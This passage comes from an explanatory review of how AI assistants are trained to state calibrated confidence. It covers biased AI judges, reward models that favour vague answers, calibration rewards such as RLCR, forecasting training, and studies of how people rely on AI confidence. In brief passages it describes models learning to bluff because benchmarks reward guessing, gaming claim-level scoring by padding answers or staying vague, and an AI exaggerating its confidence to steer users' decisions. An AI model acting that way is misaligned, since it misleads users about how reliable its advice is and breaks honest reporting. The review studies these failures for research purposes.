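| Model B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

Model B looks better under the usual scoring, so a developer who wants to top the rankings will train models to behave like it. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false statements can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They want the designers of the popular tests to change the scoring.

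"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows mathematically that a model will make some errors after its first stage of training, even if all the text it learned from was true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model will probably invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" therefore doesn't account for every false statement, but it helps to explain why later training does not teach models to admit their ignorance.

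Such a test can only include questions with known answers, so the pressure it creates acts mostly in domains where answers are easy to check. Those are also the domains where raters' checking should do most to discourage false confidence. An assistant can learn to bluff there because of the tests, and in domains where answers are hard to check because raters are less able to catch it.

Right-or-wrong scoring penalises refusals to answer, but not necessarily honest hedges. "Probably 30 September" should get the same mark as "30 September", but whether it does depends on the grader, which is often another language model.

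*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which five AI judges, given the correct answers for reference, decided whether other answers were right. Of one set of correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% without hedges but only 73.7% when the researchers added hedges. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Larger judges were generally less affected, so today's models may do better.

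Human judges who had the correct answers almost entirely ignored hedges, judging 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones correctly. This fits the idea that people stop penalising doubt when they can check, although the experiment had only nine judges and no group without the correct answers. The AI judges also had the correct answers, but most still marked hedged answers down. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore reintroduce the bias in domains where human checking would have removed it.

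The preference for firm answers can be strong enough to reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers without changing their content reduced that to 22.8%.

### Vague answers that never admit doubt

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models and AI judges favour vague answers more than people do. This seems to conflict with the evidence that firm answers score well.

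But vagueness is different from stated doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many non-specific claims where a few specific ones would be better. Asked about the benefits of exercise, a vague answer might say that it helps with weight and supports health, while a specific one explains that it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague answer contains no hedges at all. An answer about a ceasefire can have either quality without the other:

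| | No doubt stated | Doubt stated |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Several factors will shape whether the peace lasts." | "It's hard to say how things will develop." |
| Specific | "The ceasefire will hold until July." | "There's a 74% chance that the ceasefire will hold for six months." |

Later events can prove specific answers wrong, or at least worsen their Brier scores. Vague answers don't carry this risk, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this may be why people seldom penalise them in the training data. The most useful answer to the traveller, which is specific and openly uncertain, could be both proved wrong and penalised by raters.

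The researchers rewrote answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, in vague and specific versions. Four reward models and three AI judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored them. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs comparing vague and specific answers. The human labels came from the researchers, who already considered vagueness a fault, so the labels may not match what ordinary users would choose. All four reward models were also trained on the same dataset.

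Training could therefore make an assistant vague as well as overconfident. In an unpredictable domain, fluent generalities might score well because they contain no hedges and nothing a rater can dispute. This too is an inference, since the questions were about science rather than forecasts. But it gives developers a reason not to judge an assistant's honesty only by counting its hedges or false predictions.

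Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which a specific answer is preferred to a deliberately vague one. This cut the reward models' disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 percentage points and left their general accuracy almost unchanged.

### Doubt that people accept

People accept some expressions of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 experiments with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. Most experiments were about sports results, one was about deaths from COVID-19, and one was about other people's preferences. Participants made their own prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some also saw a range around that guess, with the chance that the true figure would fall inside it. In the COVID-19 experiment, for example, a statistical model's best guess might be 146,000 deaths, with a 95% chance that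 the true number would be between 140,000 and 158,000.

In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of these. The effect was small. In the sports experiments, people chose the adviser's prediction over their own about 3 percentage points more often. When predicting other people's preferences, they chose it 34.8% of the time without a range and about 41% with one, whether the range had a 75% or a 95% chance of being right.

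This is good evidence that advisers can be persuasive without hiding their doubts. It is consistent with the findings about hedges, because "I'm not sure" mainly gives people less reason to trust a best guess, while a range adds information to it and shows that the adviser has some idea of how large the error could be.

Each participant in the experiments saw one adviser and decided how far to follow the advice, whereas raters in preference training compare two answers side by side. In earlier research that Gaertig and Simmons cite, people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. A rater could therefore find an answer with a range persuasive and still choose one with a single number.

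The ranges were also about as persuasive when the advice was bad. In one experiment, people followed an adviser's random guesses 35.4% of the time when they came with a range and 31.1% of the time when they didn't. In this experiment and two others, showing people the adviser's results on past games did not clearly change the range's effect. Developers would therefore have to check that an assistant's ranges contain the outcome as often as claimed.

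If they do, a range is a promising way for an assistant to be honest without sounding evasive, whether the question is about next year's share returns or how long a patient may live. Developers could test whether preference training discourages ranges by asking raters to compare them with single confident predictions, separately for each domain.

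## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Preference training rewards a model for giving answers people like. When the right answer is known, developers can instead reward the model for being right, and can also score its stated confidence against the facts. This encourages the model to sound sure only when it is usually right, regardless of what raters prefer.

### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

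Developers often use *reinforcement learning* to train models to reason. The model generates many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated with 60% confidence scores the same as one stated with 100% confidence, so the reward doesn't favour one probability over another.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect of this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from about two thirds of the examples so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After training with right-or-wrong scoring, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, but its calibration error was 37 percentage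 points and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be 100% sure would get the same results.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had mixed effects on calibration, although Puri says in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a summary by MIT's computer science department, that it actively hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 53 to 37 points because the model learned to get more questions right. On six other tests, where its accuracy barely changed, the error rose from 40 to 46 points.

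### How RLCR works

The alternative that Damani and colleagues propose is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It has four steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It considers how sure it should be and states a probability, *q*.
3. A program checks the answer against the known one and sets *o* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The model earns *o* − (*q* − *o*)², which is the score for correctness minus the Brier penalty.

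A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.04 with 20% confidence.

Suppose a model can be right at best 95% of the time in one domain and 55% of the time in another. These are its average Brier penalties:

| Accuracy in the domain | Model says 95% | Model says 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.2075 |
| 55% | 0.4075 | 0.2475 |

The model scores best by stating 95% confidence in the first domain and 55% in the second. If it couldn't tell the domains apart and stated 75% in both, its penalty would average 0.04 more per answer. Training therefore rewards it for detecting whatever distinguishes them, and nobody has to write a rule about domains or look up the experts' record. The same incentive applies within a domain, for example between rain tomorrow and rain next week. The model is rewarded for matching its confidence to its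 own accuracy, which may be better or worse than the experts'.

However, the incentive applies only to the kinds of question in the training data. A model trained on questions about arithmetic and rain gets no correction for the confidence it states about share prices.

The Brier penalty alone would have a loophole, because a model could write nonsense, give it a 0% chance of being right, and pay nothing. The score for correctness removes this temptation. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model says so, it earns on average

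*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues show that some other proper scoring rules would not work here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of −0.19 (0.5 − 0.69), while a deliberately wrong answer would earn 0.

In their experiments, RLCR made the model much better calibrated at almost no cost in accuracy:

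| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six new tests: accuracy | Six new tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The reward reduced calibration error much more than the instructions did. Telling the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points even without that analysis. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, later used an equivalent reward on other factual questions and cut calibration error from 38 to 5 points.

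An average error of 21 points on new tests is still large. It could mean that answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right only 59% of the time. When asked the same question repeatedly, the RLCR model also gave incompatible answers whose probabilities added up to more than 100%. Friedman's national security officials made the same mistake.

### A logarithmic version

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the nonsense loophole differently, by training only the model's confidence rating. The model first writes an answer and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. If the rating corresponds to a probability *q*, the reward before rescaling is ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

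The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes near-certain wrong answers more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6, but increases the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98. The logarithmic score therefore suits questions where false certainty does the most harm. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers keep *q* slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 when they calculate the reward.

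On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, *Rewarding Doubt* reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 34.6 to 2.3 points and left its accuracy at 63%. Leng and colleagues' two fixes to preference training left errors of 33 and 36 points on the same test. This difference is expected because those fixes use a reward model's score for an answer, while *Rewarding Doubt* uses the correct answer.

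### Training on forecasts

To train a model to forecast, developers use events that happened after its original training data ended. They show the model only news from before a chosen date, ask for a probability, and score the probability against what happened.

A team at the company Lightning Rod Labs has published several experiments of this kind. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score as the reward and drew questions from the prediction exchange Polymarket. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a logarithmic reward and questions that a program wrote from news articles. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which Tetlock co-wrote, compared five scoring rules.

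*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained a forecasting model on questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan et al., 2026) left the forecasting model unchanged and trained a much smaller one, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, to correct its forecasts.

| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Brier score | Calibration error (points) |
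|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | 0.215 → 0.190 | 8.9 → 6.2 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | 0.247 → 0.179 | 21.8 → 10.4 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, logarithmic reward | GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 generated | 0.186 → 0.165 | 11.0 → 4.3 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,000 generated, 2,000 from Metaculus | 0.185 → 0.157 | 16.4 → 8.4 |
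| Dai and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 with calibrator | 7,824 from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.146 → 0.125 | 10.4 → 2.7 |

The test questions differed between rows, so the rows show how much each method helped but not which model forecasts best. The scores for Chandak and colleagues' model come from tests by Dai and colleagues. The 0.190 in the first row comes from averaging seven forecasts per question, which accounts for some of the gain.

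Every method improved both measures, but training mostly improved how the models used the probability scale and did much less to help them tell which events would happen. In the comparison of five scoring rules, when one event happened and another did not, the model gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72.5% of the time before training and only 73.5% to 75.1% of the time afterwards.

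Dai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They applied a standard correction to the untrained Qwen3-32B, replacing each stated probability with one that fitted past outcomes. Brier had advised his rain forecaster to make a similar adjustment. The corrected model had a Brier score of 0.137 on their questions, the same as the *Future-as-Label* version, although the correction does almost nothing to improve how a model ranks events.

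The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator also produces a distribution over possible probabilities, built from beta distributions, which a simple correction can't do. The distribution's average is the forecast, and its spread shows the uncertainty in that forecast. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. US intelligence analysts make a similar distinction between likelihood and confidence.

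A single outcome is not enough to determine the right spread, because a narrow and a wide distribution with the same mean predict the event equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. Its forecasts tended to be less accurate when the spread was wide. The models' stated confidence, whether in words or numbers, was a much less reliable guide to their errors.

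### Details that can spoil the reward

A proper scoring rule can stop being proper because of how the training algorithm uses it. A common algorithm collects several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation is usually harmless when answers are scored as right or wrong, but it can make forecasts overconfident.

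Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The table shows the training signal for the 100% forecast:

| | Event happens (90%) | Event does not happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dividing | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| After dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so training discourages the 100% forecast. The division makes every gain and loss the same size, so training encourages that forecast. In 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. The figure was 7.9% for a model trained without it, though that model sometimes produced gibberish and needed other safeguards.

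A reward can also make a model guess too rarely. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained with the RLCR reward answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, to about 40% of questions. This happens because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than the 0 for "Unknown". When the researchers added another point for each right answer, which raises that average to 0.0525, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy improved.

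An assistant that had learned to say "Unknown" would be well calibrated, but it would leave out guesses that are useful in unpredictable domains. For example, a rare disease may be worth testing for even if the patient probably doesn't have it, and this assistant would never mention the disease to a doctor.

The choice of proper scoring rule also matters, even though all of them give the best expected score for stating the true probability. Turtel and colleagues compared five rules, and the one that gives most weight to errors near 50% left a calibration error of 9.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the logarithmic rule. They did only one training run for most of the rules, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

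### Whether calibration carries over to new domains

Most of the advice people want is about topics that no training set covers well, so developers need calibration to carry over from the domains where they can train it. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

RLCR improved calibration on new tests, and Chandak and colleagues found that training their model on forecasts improved its calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. *Rewarding Doubt* had less consistent results. After the model was trained on general knowledge, its calibration error fell from 44.8 to 11.5 points on medical exam questions but rose from 28.2 to 29.3 on common-sense questions.

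Calibration can fail to carry over even between two collections of forecasting questions. Dai and colleagues tested several models on 3,208 questions from the exchange Kalshi, which none of the training sets had used. The *Future-as-Label* model had a calibration error of 15.9 points, compared with 9.7 for its untrained version. The standard corrections also made calibration worse. Chandak and colleagues' model did slightly better than its untrained version, and the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator reduced the error to about 6 points. But the calibrator's developers had left out weather, sports and cryptocurrency as too hard to model, so this test doesn't measure calibration on those subjects.

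The most direct test comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. The hypotheses were about how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were no better than they would have been if the models had always answered 50%.

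The researchers then trained a model on two domains at a time and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over to the new domain, but its discrimination did not. On the Brier score, it kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance for drug effects but only 26% for genetic variants.

In an unfamiliar domain, it is safer for an assistant to lose discrimination than calibration, because it would then give probabilities close to the base rate, which would be unhelpful but honest. But Igoe and colleagues had arranged for exactly half the hypotheses in each domain to be true, and they say this may be why calibration carried over. A model that had only learned to stay near 50% would have looked well calibrated in all three domains.

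Base rates differ between domains. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, the event happened in 27% of the training questions. A model that learned to forecast around 27% would be about 33 points too low in a domain where 60% of events happen. A difference in base rates may partly explain the poor results on Kalshi.

Discrimination did carry over in the RLCR experiments. On the six new tests, a right answer had a 68% chance of getting a higher probability than a wrong one, up from 54% before training. The tasks may explain the difference. An RLCR model judges its own answers, and the signs of an unreliable answer may be similar in many subjects, whereas judging a hypothesis about genetic variants requires knowing which experiments are relevant to it.

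Most of the cases in which calibration or discrimination carried over involved short questions with definite answers. These results are weak evidence that a model calibrated on trivia will be calibrated on questions about ceasefires, so developers would have to check its stated confidence against real outcomes.

### The shortage of outcomes

Such a check takes more outcomes than many domains can supply. Suppose a model says 70% about a series of ceasefires and is right 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a standard statistical test, researchers need about

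[(1.96√(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 170

independent cases. Here is how long that might take, with invented but plausible rates:

| Forecasts given a 70% chance | Independent cases per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow in one town | 35 | 5 |
| A ceasefire will last six months | 5 | 34 |
| The stock market will rise over the next year | 1 | 170 |

A weather service can shorten the wait by combining results from many towns. Combining cases helps much less when they tend to go wrong together. If the errors of *n* forecasts have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth only about

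*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, forecasts for 1,000 companies over the same quarter are worth about ten.

Those 170 cases would test one level of confidence on one kind of question. Training takes thousands of cases, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the rewards from real events as sparse and delayed. Some outcomes, such as whether sanctions worked, may never become clear.

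More predictable domains often also supply more outcomes to learn from. A model can learn from the same feedback that made rain forecasters well calibrated, but where human experts lacked such feedback, a model trained on outcomes will usually lack it too. Share prices are an exception, because they supply plenty of clear outcomes from which a model could learn that it can hardly predict them.

### Substitutes for waiting

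Developers can avoid the delay by using questions about past events, as most of the forecasting experiments did, but the answers can leak to the model. Xu et al. warn that its training data may already include the events it is supposed to predict. News pages found through a search engine may include later updates. The questions can also give away the answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' program had selected contained the answer, even though they had told it to avoid this. Training on the questions without fixing the leaks made the model worse at forecasting.

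Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once. A model trained on the same questions again memorised the outcomes. Even a single pass can reinforce bad reasoning, because rewarding a model for one outcome can, as Xu et al. note, encourage reasoning that merely justifies it. If a ceasefire with a 90% chance of holding breaks down, training favours whichever argument made a breakdown seem likely. The effects of such unlikely outcomes average out over thousands of questions, but may not over a few dozen.

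Developers also can't use historical questions to test a model's five-year forecasts on events it hasn't read about, because its training data usually ends only a year or two before they use it. *FutureWorld* (2026) asks a model about events that have not happened yet, so it can't have read the answers, and trains it once the results are known. The model's forecasts improved over eight days of training, but in that time it could learn only from questions that resolved within days.

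Developers can measure expert disagreement immediately, even for questions that will never have a clear answer. If ten oncologists' estimates of a patient's survival range from three months to three years, a model can learn to give a wide range too. But experts can agree and still be wrong. The finance executives whom Ben-David and colleagues surveyed gave ranges that were far too narrow, and a model trained to match them would copy the mistake. The human forecasts that Dai and colleagues used were good, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions. They knew this only because the questions had been resolved, and developers most need a substitute for outcomes when questions have not been resolved.

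Developers can generate as many outcomes as they want in simulated worlds, and can replay a crisis with and without sanctions, as researchers are doing with the game Freeciv. But a model trained on these outcomes may learn how predictable the simulation is instead of how predictable the world is. A simulation with too few surprises would make the model overconfident about real crises.

A good simulator usually needs real outcomes to learn from. Igoe and colleagues trained one to simulate the results of biology experiments, and the simulated results were at least as useful as real past results for choosing the next experiment. But the simulator had learned from tens of thousands of real experiments, and diplomacy has no comparable record.

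For events that resolve within months, historical questions are probably the best of these substitutes, provided developers remove the leaks. None of the substitutes can show that a model's probabilities are right for long-range politics or the effects of policies. An assistant can still give a probability on such questions, but it should explain that nobody has been able to check its record on them.

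### Confidence in words

Most of these experiments trained models to attach a number to a short answer, whereas an assistant usually writes several paragraphs and expresses uncertainty in words. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

One approach is to train a model to rate its confidence in each claim of a long answer separately. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this for questions with several correct answers, and the model's calibration error fell from 53 to 8 points. A model trained only on single-answer questions also improved on this task, with its error falling to 18 points.

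A model's wording can also be trained by its effect on a listener. In LACIE, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues used for comparison, a second model plays the listener, and the first learns wording that makes the listener as confident as it should be. This needs no fixed scale for words like "probably". On TriviaQA, LACIE's calibration error was 12 points, much lower than an untrained model's but higher than the 2 points from training a model to state its confidence as a number. LACIE also depends on the listener model interpreting hedges as people do.

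Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker whenever it became uncertain while reasoning. These were the rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, using the marker earns a higher expected reward when 3.5*p* is greater than 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 57%. A model that learned this perfectly would use the marker only below that threshold. A developer could give ordinary hedges a definite meaning in the same way, and could set a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia.

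The model learned the rule only partly. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%.

To train a model on whole answers about a ceasefire, a developer could combine these methods. A second model would split each answer into claims, convert each hedge into a probability, and score the claims once the outcomes were known. The model in training could exploit this scoring in at least two ways, by making claims too vague to score or by padding its answer with obvious ones. Padding would work because, under the RLCR reward, a claim that is 99% likely to be true earns 0.98 on average, while a useful forecast with a 60% chance earns 0.36. Requiring every answer to cover a fixed list of questions, such as whether the ceasefire will last six months, would make both harder.

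Even then, the score would measure only stated confidence. A recommendation such as "see a doctor this week" is neither true nor false, so to train a model to give such advice, a developer would have to set one penalty for a needless visit and another for a missed cancer.

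## What the cases share and where they differ

The proposal that an assistant should advise firmly only where experts have a good record depends on five premises:

1. Domains differ in how accurate anyone can be.
2. An assistant is more accurate in domains where greater accuracy is possible.
3. An assistant can't judge single questions well enough to ignore the domain's record.
4. An assistant's stated confidence should equal its accuracy.
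5. An assistant's firmness should follow its stated confidence.

If all five were true, AI advice should be firmer in more predictable domains, and experts' track record in a domain would be a reasonable guide to how predictable it is. Some of the five have much better evidence than others.

### Domains differ, but so do the questions within them

Forecasters predict tomorrow's rain far better than fund managers predict share prices, but accuracy can vary just as much within a domain. The Weather Channel's rain forecasts were skilful one day ahead but worse than the base rate nine days ahead, so a nine-day forecast is more like a share tip than a one-day forecast. Similarly, internists got about half of the easier written cases right and almost none of the harder ones.

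In weather, prognosis and politics, much of the variation in predictability comes from how far ahead one is forecasting. Share prices are the exception, since even tomorrow's change is hard to predict.

The first premise is therefore true of kinds of question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether someone will survive for a year, but only roughly true of whole domains.

### An assistant's accuracy follows the domain's only loosely

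A domain's predictability limits how accurate an assistant's advice can be. The advice can be far less accurate than that if the assistant lacks a current weather forecast or, like the chatbots in the British medical trial, doesn't get all the facts from its users.

AI can do better than the experts' record. The best AI forecasters now come close to superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, and superforecasters did much better than the political experts in Tetlock's first study. A developer who set an assistant's confidence by the experts' record instead of the assistant's own could make it too sure about rain and not sure enough about elections.

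Direct comparisons across domains, such as Lu's, don't settle the matter, because the questions differ so much from one domain to the next.

### When a domain's record improves a model's estimate

The domain's record is useful because current models can't reliably estimate how likely they are to be right on each question. GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities, for example, matched its accuracy more closely on hard diagnoses than on medical exam questions. To interpret a high probability from the model, a user also needs to know how the model has done on similar questions.

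Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a ceasefire will last six months, and its claims of this kind have proved right 60% of the time. A simple way to combine the two figures is a weighted average. If the model's figure has a weight of *w*, the estimate is

*w* × 90% + (1 − *w*) × 60%.

With a weight of 0.4, this comes to 72%.

The weight should depend on the model's past results. Suppose 72% of the ceasefire claims it made with 90% confidence came true, and 56% of those it made with 50% confidence did. The share that came true rose by 16 points while stated confidence rose by 40, so the weight is 16/40, or 0.4. If the 90% claims had come true no more often than the 50% claims, the weight would be zero and the best estimate would always be 60%. A model whose confidence better separates true claims from false ones should get a higher weight. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate for a 90% claim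 would be 84%.

This average assumes that the model's stated confidence is right overall, so that it also averages 60%. If the model is overconfident and its stated confidence averages 80%, 90% is only 10 points above its usual level, and the estimate should be 60% plus 0.4 × 10 points, or 64%.

With hundreds of past cases, a developer could look up how often the model's 90% claims came true. The weighted average helps when there are too few such claims for a reliable figure, as will usually be the case for ceasefires.

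It also matters which claims count as similar. Suppose half of a model's medical claims are about drug interactions and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are about survival times and are right 30% of the time. Its record for medicine as a whole is 60%. Here is what happens to a 90% claim of each type, again with a weight of 0.4:

| Type of claim | Using the record for medicine | Using the record for that type |
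|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 72% | 90% |
| Survival time | 72% | 54% |

Using the broad record makes the assistant 18 points too cautious about drugs and 18 points too confident about survival. But narrow types have shorter records, which give less precise success rates. A 60% success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points after 200 independent cases and 11 points after 20. A developer can reduce this error by moving the rate from a short record part of the way towards the broader group's rate, just as the developer moves the model's figure towards the record.

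The third premise is therefore true for now, but it will matter less as models get better at judging their own answers. It will probably stay true longest for questions like those about the effects of sanctions, where a model has no record that could justify a high weight.

### When overstated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people can make better decisions when an AI overstates its confidence than when its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

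Participants answered 32 either-or questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city from a photo, spotting sarcasm, or guessing a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then change their own. The "AI" answer was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

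In a first round, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict how people would react to advice and used it to find the exaggeration that would most improve people's final answers. For example, a confidence of 70% might become 80%, according to the university's own account, *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2022). In new experiments with 50 people per task, those who saw the exaggerated figures were about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the original ones.

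This seems to be because people tended to ignore advice given with 60% or 70% confidence, even when it was better than their own guess. Someone who is right 65% of the time would gain 5 percentage points of accuracy by always following advice that is right 70% of the time, but gains nothing if they ignore it.

The conditions favoured exaggeration. The AI was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%, so following it more often usually helped. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the AI was most accurate. Participants also never found out whether a particular answer was right, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or people who adapt to an AI over time, and they describe their methods as "not currently suitable for practical use".

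The study also measured success by whether people chose the right one of two answers. Exaggeration never changes which answer the AI favours, because it moves every probability away from 50%. But many decisions depend on a threshold other than 50%. Exaggerating 70% to 80% multiplies the odds by 12/7. Exaggerating a 12% chance of rain by the same amount divides the odds by 12/7, which lowers the chance to about 7%. The couple planning a wedding should hire a tent at 12%, because their threshold is 10%, but at 7% they would go without one.

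### When overstated confidence does harm

In other experiments, exaggeration made decisions worse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each person saw one of three levels of confidence:

| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in their accuracy (points) |
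|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

As in the Stanford study, people followed a more confident AI more often. But this AI was wrong more often than the Stanford one, and following it more often led people to accept more of its mistakes. Only 26% of the people using the overconfident AI realised it was overconfident.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants when the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then recognised the overconfidence, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected too many good ones. Their results were not significantly better overall.

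In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reply directly to the Stanford study. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them and described its confidence as high, medium or low. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 points if the AI was confident about right answers and unsure about wrong ones, but by only 2 points if the reverse was true.

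This shows how much harm confident mistakes can do, but it does not refute the Stanford result. Fregosi and colleagues call the two kinds of advice calibrated and miscalibrated, but the contrast is closer to perfect versus reversed discrimination. An AI that overstates its confidence by 10 points on every answer still gives the highest confidence to the answers most likely to be right.

Exaggerated confidence may also stop working once users have experience with an AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them immediately after each judgement whether they were correct. With an overconfident AI, people were correct 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, about as often as with an AI whose confidence the researchers had not raised or lowered. People had much more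 trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

Users who learn to treat an assistant's 80% as 70% will be no more persuaded by the exaggerated figure than by an honest 70%. They could learn this fairly quickly from forecasts of tomorrow's rain. Li and Steyvers expect it to be harder when people find out the truth late or never, as with a five-year political forecast. Exaggeration would then mislead users for longest in the domains where they most need to know how unreliable the advice is. Someone who learns to discount an assistant's share tips might also discount its advice about a mole, but each of these experiments used only one task, so they can't show whether that happens.

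### How people use an AI's confidence

Even an honest confidence figure may have little effect on users. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that its effect depended heavily on how good the explanation was. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37% to only about 50%, though they would probably have done much better by copying every answer. Explanations did not improve their accuracy further.

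One reason may be that people misjudge their own ability. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the chance that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Some had help from a calibrated AI that was more accurate than the average participant. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their ability more accurately gained more from the AI, and people who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most.

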